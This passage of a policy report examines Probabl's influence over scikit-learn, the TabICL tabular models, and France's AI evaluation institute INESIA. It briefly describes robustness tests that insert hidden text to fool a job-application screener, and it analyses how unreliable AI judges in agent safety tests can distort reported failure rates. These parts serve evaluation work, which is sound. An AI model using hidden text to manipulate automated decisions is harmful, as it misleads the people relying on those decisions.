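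Lechelle regards open source as the main way for Europe to catch up, because a customer who controls the code can change supplier. He wants public buyers to require open source and the state to buy from companies that maintain it. He criticised Dinum, the government's digital directorate, for writing its own software. His model is Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds critical open-source components wherever they come from. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, was not convinced by his criticism of Dinum. She replied that most of the state's digital spending goes elsewhere, and that the German agency mostly funds low-level components while Dinum builds finished tools for civil servants.

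The argument about changing supplier is a good one, and scikit-learn illustrates it, since no foreign company can withdraw the code from its users. Probabl's history fits less well with Lechelle's claim to the inquiry that European suppliers need no further funding because money arrives once they have orders. The company started with state backing and a team that had built its expertise on public salaries, well before it had a product to sell. The German agency is also an awkward example, because if a public body can pay directly to maintain important software, it is less obvious that scikit-learn needed a company with shareholders.

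### Who decides what enters the code

Lechelle did not discuss the risk that a company might steer a common good to suit its own customers. Probabl could try to make the licence proprietary, keep the best features for paying clients, or direct its developers' time to whatever sells.

The licence is the safest of the three. "We won't change the licence," Lechelle told Sifted, and Probabl has written its commitment to open source into its bylaws. Inria holds the copyright only on what its own employees wrote, so Probabl does not own the library. If Probabl did produce a closed version, others could continue developing the last open one.

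Varoquaux has ruled out "open core", in which a company gives away a basic version and sells the complete one. Probabl intends to charge for features that large organisations need and volunteers rarely want to write, such as access control and regulatory compliance. That is a sensible division, though compliance could be hard to classify, since a small hospital also has to show how it tested a model.

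The company's board is meant to keep it to these promises. Outside investors form one electoral college, founders and employees another, and public institutions a third. Varoquaux wrote that this would "hopefully" keep Probabl aligned with its mission, but that is hard to judge without knowing how votes are divided among the colleges.

Probabl's board has no authority over the code. Lechelle calls the company the library's "official and exclusive operator", but it officially operates only the brand. The project's core contributors decide what goes into scikit-learn, under rules they adopted in February 2019, before Probabl existed. Of the 49 eligible developers, 26 voted in favour and the rest did not vote (Mueller, 2019, *New Governance document accepted!*).

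Under scikit-learn's current rules, anyone can propose a change. A change to the code needs the approval of two core contributors and no objection from the others. If someone objects, the proposer can ask for a vote, which requires a two-thirds majority. Without that majority, the question goes to a Technical Committee of seven senior maintainers, who try to reach a consensus and decide by simple majority if they have not reached one within a month. Changes to the principles of the programming interface also need a detailed public proposal.

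Varoquaux and Olivier Grisel, who sit on the Technical Committee, helped found Probabl, according to Wolf (2025). A third member, Adrin Jalali, joined its staff in 2024. If all three are still involved and vote together, Probabl is one vote short of a majority on the committee. At least five of the library's 19 maintainers have worked for Probabl or helped found it, and the rules set no limit on how many votes one employer's staff can hold.

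Varoquaux's position shows how closely the institutions overlap. In 2024 Inria allowed him to spend 10% of his time advising Probabl. He took no pay from the company and held one of the smallest founder's stakes. In January 2026 he became its chief science officer, which he announced in *Stepping up as probabl’s CSO to supercharge scikit-learn and its ecosystem* (Varoquaux, 2026). He has been open about these interests, but he now leads an Inria research team, helps to direct a company and has a vote on the library that both depend on.

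These safeguards would probably stop an open takeover, because a single core contributor can block a change and force a vote. They are weaker against gradual drift. Probabl had nine people working on open source in 2024, and in most projects the people paid to work on them set the direction. Outsiders can object only to changes they have had time to read, and they cannot make Probabl's staff work on something else. Inria had much the same influence when it employed the team, but it had no investors expecting a return.

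### Pretrained models for tables

Varoquaux's research team at Inria, SODA, has been working on a possible successor to many of scikit-learn's methods. Its model, TabICL, has trained on millions of artificial tables, whereas a conventional model starts from scratch with each new table. The user gives TabICL the rows with known answers and the rows to predict, and it returns predictions in one pass without further training. Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

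Models of this type have difficulty with large tables. TabPFNv2, the leading one in early 2025, compares cells across both rows and columns, so for a table with *n* rows and *m* columns, the number of operations grows as *n*²*m* + *nm*². TabICL first compresses each row into a single list of numbers and then compares whole rows, which reduces the growth to *n*² + *nm*². With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, TabICL needs about a fiftieth as many operations by this rough count.

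The measured gain is smaller but still large. In *TabICL* (2025), Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues tested the model on 200 classification datasets and found it as accurate as TabPFNv2 and up to ten times faster. On the roughly 50 datasets with more than 10,000 rows, it beat both TabPFNv2 and CatBoost, a strong conventional method based on decision trees.

A year later, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, extended the approach to predicting numbers as well as categories. They generate each artificial table from a random network of causes and effects, and discard tables from which a simple model can learn nothing. For categories, they train TabICLv2 to give the correct answer the highest possible probability. For numbers, they train it to predict 999 quantiles, the values that the answer should fall below 0.1% of the time, 0.2% of the time and so on. On long tables, such models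 spread their attention over so many rows that they give too little to the relevant ones. To correct this, the researchers sharpen the model's attention as the number of rows grows.

The more varied artificial data mattered most. When Qu and colleagues trained the new design on the old data, it did worse than the original TabICL.

Without any tuning, TabICLv2 beat the previous leader, a tuned and combined version of RealTabPFN-2.5, on both TabArena (51 datasets) and TALENT (300 datasets). On 50,000 rows of data, it was also more than ten times as fast as the related TabPFN-2.5 on a high-end graphics processor. It has about 28 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. Its main training took the equivalent of 24.5 days on one such processor. The team released the training code and the data generator, so outsiders can rebuild the model and check the results.

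The lead did not last long. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported a clear win on TabArena in May 2026, and its successor came out in September. Prior Labs's *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an 80% win rate for the new model against TabICLv2 on TALENT. Prior Labs was testing its own product, which has about eight times as many parameters as TabICLv2. TabICLv2 was still the strongest pretrained model from any other developer on four of the report's seven benchmarks, though for two of those four Prior Labs used older published results that left out more recent competitors.

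Tuned conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 in some of the situations that matter most in practice. On BeyondArena, a benchmark built to be closer to real use, they do better on very large tables, though TabPFN-3.5 matches them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. They also do better on data from a later period than the training data and on groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. Qu and colleagues left such changes between training and use to future work.

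## What Inria does inside INESIA

Hospitals that buy a predictive model need to know whether it will work on their own patients, but few can test this alone. INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, is partly responsible for developing the tests. Clara Chappaz, then secretary of state for AI, inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, just before the Paris AI summit.

INESIA is a partnership of four existing public bodies: Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national testing laboratory LNE, and the digital-platform centre PEReN. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the prime minister, and the economy ministry's DGE steer it. INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire anyone or sign a contract in its own name.

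*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls INESIA a first in Europe. This can only be true of the European Union, because Britain opened its own institute in 2023.

### Four members and two supervisors

LNE has the longest testing record of the four. It has specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics (LNE, 2025). ANSSI knows how attackers break into systems, and PEReN's data scientists examine platforms for regulators. Inria brings researchers and, as a programme agency, the means to involve other institutions. Before INESIA's launch, it already had agreements with the other three and had worked with them on evaluation for more than a year.

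LNE lists three missions for the partnership: to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, to secure advanced models, and to support regulation.

The two supervisors have more authority over some of the four members than over others. ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN and PEReN comes under the DGE, while Inria and LNE are separate public establishments with their own boards. The SGDSN can therefore instruct ANSSI but has to persuade Sportisse, who takes part as the head of a partner institution.

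The SGDSN says it is good at persuasion. Agnès Romatet-Espagne, its director of international, strategic and technological affairs, described its methods at a defence committee hearing in May 2026, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2026). Once ministers' offices have approved a recommendation, her staff call the ministries together, name a lead for each task, set deadlines and check that people meet them. She called the SGDSN a "consensus factory". She was talking about foreign interference and sabotage, but a body that works this way is a reasonable choice to run a partnership that has no one in charge.

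At the same hearing, the deputy José Gonzalez cited an SGDSN roadmap for 2026–2027 as confirmation of how serious cyberattacks had become, but INESIA was not mentioned.

LNE names France 2030 as a source of financial support for INESIA but gives no amount. INESIA's staff have to be on other bodies' payrolls, so calculating its total cost would require knowing how much time each member's employees spend on INESIA.

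### The research programme

Inria's main task is to lead INESIA's research programme. Le Voyer, its AI programme director, said in the Inria interview of early 2025 that the programme would run through Inria's programme agency and involve the whole French scientific community, and that researchers at universities and other institutions had already helped design it. Le Voyer's colleague Karteek Alahari said the programme was needed because new models come out every month and many teams around the world study how to evaluate them, but nobody organises the effort.

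Inria announced its 13.5-million-euro evaluation programme on 22 September 2026, nearly 20 months after INESIA's launch. According to LaLIST, it falls under the programme agency and France 2030, so it appears to be the programme Le Voyer had promised. Its budget is less than a fifth of PEPR IA's, but it could still pay for substantial work on test methods, which mostly needs people, though repeated tests of large models also need a lot of computing time.

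Alahari also called Inria a "neutral actor" that can work with everyone. Inria is more neutral than a company that tests its own product, but it owns part of Probabl, whose customers build the kind of predictive model that INESIA's methods should cover, and it has chosen to favour French companies as partners. These ties are a good reason for LNE or another body to carry out the tests when an Inria spin-off or partner has a stake in the result, though they don't disqualify Inria from research on evaluation.

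Security could also make it harder to involve the whole scientific community. The SGDSN oversees France's "restricted-regime zones", about 1,500 laboratories that people can enter only after a background check. At the May hearing, the left-wing deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin complained that these zones were turning institutes like Inria into "bunkers". He said researchers could be refused access without written reasons, and cited a postdoc in Bordeaux whom he believed the authorities had excluded for her environmental activism. Romatet-Espagne replied that the authorities refuse only 2% of requests and that people can appeal.

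Research on whether a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid may well need restricted access. Most research on accuracy or bias does not, and it benefits when outsiders can repeat the tests. Inria will have to keep the two kinds of research separate if it wants university teams, many of which recruit abroad, to take part.

### Tests for the AI Act

Le Voyer saw one big difference between INESIA and its foreign counterparts, which mostly study the dangers of advanced models. INESIA would work within the AI Act, the European Union's AI regulation, and produce metrics, methods and test protocols for the systems the Act regulates, including ordinary ones. He took Articles 8 to 15 of the Act as the guide.

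These articles apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or forms part of a medical device. Article 8 requires providers to comply with the other seven, some of which are much easier to test than others.

| Article | What it requires | What an evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Whether the provider's own tests cover foreseeable misuse |
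| 10 | Suitable, well-managed data | Gaps, errors and biases in the training and test data |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Whether an outsider can follow and repeat the provider's tests |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Whether the logs allow an investigator to reconstruct an incident |
| 13 | Clear information for users | Whether the system performs as the instructions claim |
| 14 | Human oversight | Whether supervisors notice wrong outputs and overrule them |
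| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Error rates on new, altered or hostile inputs |

Article 15 is the closest to ordinary machine-learning research. For software that sorts job applications, a tester could measure errors on applications the system has never seen, then reword them without changing their content and count how many decisions change. Another test would add hidden text designed to fool the system. The Act sets no limit on how many decisions may change. It calls for the European Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which gives LNE and Inria a clear opportunity to contribute.

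Article 14 is much harder to test because it requires studying people as well as software. A recruiter who sees 200 correct recommendations in a row may stop reading them, and no benchmark run on the model alone will reveal that.

Articles 8 to 15 of the Act don't cover the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, although Le Voyer spoke of covering the "entire field" of the Act's obligations. Those models have their own chapter, which the European Commission enforces. INESIA's mission to secure advanced models therefore needs a different set of tests from the one Inria took as its guide.

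The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By April, EU legislators were negotiating a delay to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products, according to a commercial guide to the Act by Glacis (2026).

Under the original dates, Inria would have announced its research programme seven weeks after companies had to comply. The proposed delay would give it about 14 months before the deadline for stand-alone systems. That is enough time to turn existing methods into usable protocols, but a doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 would normally finish in 2029, after both proposed deadlines. The first tests will therefore have to rely mainly on what LNE and Inria already know how to do.

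### The French leaderboard and the joint tests

Inria's clearest early contribution to INESIA was a leaderboard, a table that compares language models by their test scores. In the Inria interview, Le Voyer announced one for French, with LNE, the national AI coordinator's office, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and GENCI, which provides French researchers with supercomputers. One of its tests would use questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam.

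This is useful to a French ministry or company, because developers test their models mostly in English and a good English score may not carry over to French. Exam questions risk data leakage, since past papers are online, often with answers, and may be in a model's training data. France sets new papers every year, though, so the testers could use only those written after a model's training ended. Even then, a buyer could learn from the leaderboard how capable a model is in French, but very little about how safe it is.

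INESIA also represents France in the international network of AI safety institutes, which had ten members when France joined. The network runs joint tests, in which several countries try the same methods on the same models. The second joint test, in February 2025, covered ten languages, including French.

The third began in July 2025 and dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. France was one of nine participants, but Inria may not have contributed, since any of INESIA's four members could have done the French work and LNE had the most experience with it.

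The network's January 2026 paper on the exercise focused more on how to test agents than on which was best. Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model to judge the results. In the exercise, AI judges disagreed with human evaluators in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for another.

Suppose an agent does 100 test runs, and human evaluators, whom we take to be right, find 20 failures. An AI judge that disagrees with them on 23 runs could report almost anything:

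| Failures the judge misses | Safe runs it marks as failures | Failure rate it reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 43% |
| 8 | 15 | 27% |
| 11 | 12 | 21% |
| 20 | 3 | 3% |

The 21% is the most misleading result because it is almost exactly right only because the judge's mistakes cancel out. The judge missed more than half of the real failures, and more than half of the runs it flagged were fine. A developer who used its verdicts to fix the agent would mostly fix the wrong things. The same number of disagreements, 28, could have produced a reported rate anywhere from 8% to 48%.

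More runs would reduce the effect of chance but leave the judge's errors in place. A better remedy is to have people grade a random sample, which shows how often the judge catches a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm. The tester can then correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the second row of the table, the judge catches 12 of 20 failures (60%) and wrongly flags 15 of 80 safe runs (18.75%). The corrected rate is (27 − 18.75) ÷ (60 − 18.75), or 20%, which is what the human evaluators found. The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the remaining runs as on the sample, so testers have to repeat the human grading when they change the task, the language or the agent. A national research programme on evaluation is a good place for this work.

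INESIA's own publications came later. On 7 December 2026, Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* reported the first publications from France's "national monitoring institute", evidently INESIA. The article presented them as part of France's attempt to gain influence over AI security while it lags far behind the United States and China in building models.

### Is a partnership enough?

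The main argument for the partnership is speed. A new agency would have needed a legal basis, a building and a recruitment drive, and would have competed with LNE and Inria for the same specialists. INESIA could use LNE and Inria staff from its first day. The wait for the research programme and the first publications weakens this argument, though the members' earlier work and the joint tests support it.

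Unlike INESIA, Britain's AI Security Institute is a single organisation inside the science ministry, with its own director. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Inria's evaluation programme has 13.5 million euros in total, but this is a poor basis for comparison because it excludes what ANSSI, LNE and PEReN spend on INESIA. Overall spending on INESIA could be small or fairly large.

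There is firmer evidence that INESIA's legal position is weak. In April 2026 Glacis described it as a coordination body without a statutory designation. The government had given ANSSI responsibility for cybersecurity under the AI Act, while a bill to name all the French authorities was still before Parliament. Under the Act, a market surveillance authority can demand documents and data, and in some cases source code, from the provider of a high-risk system. INESIA cannot demand anything, so it has to rely on an authority that can or on a company's voluntary cooperation.

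Goodwill matters even more for the most advanced models. Since 2024, American developers have given the British institute models to test before release. European bodies have had a harder time. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra for cyber risks in September 2026, but only after late access and a technical incident.

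Two weeks later, Washington refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models for independent evaluation (Saillofest, 2026, *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*). The American government wanted to see new models first. A French agency with a director and a large budget would have faced the same refusal, so this problem has little to do with how France organised INESIA.

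INESIA has no single person in charge, a problem France could fix. If Inria wants to study a method for three years and the DGE needs a protocol in six months, the two supervisors have to agree on what comes first, and neither can give Sportisse orders. Roles were also unclear in the wider AI strategy, and the long vacancy in the national coordinator's post fell within INESIA's first 14 months. A director with their own small budget could settle such questions without the state merging the four bodies.
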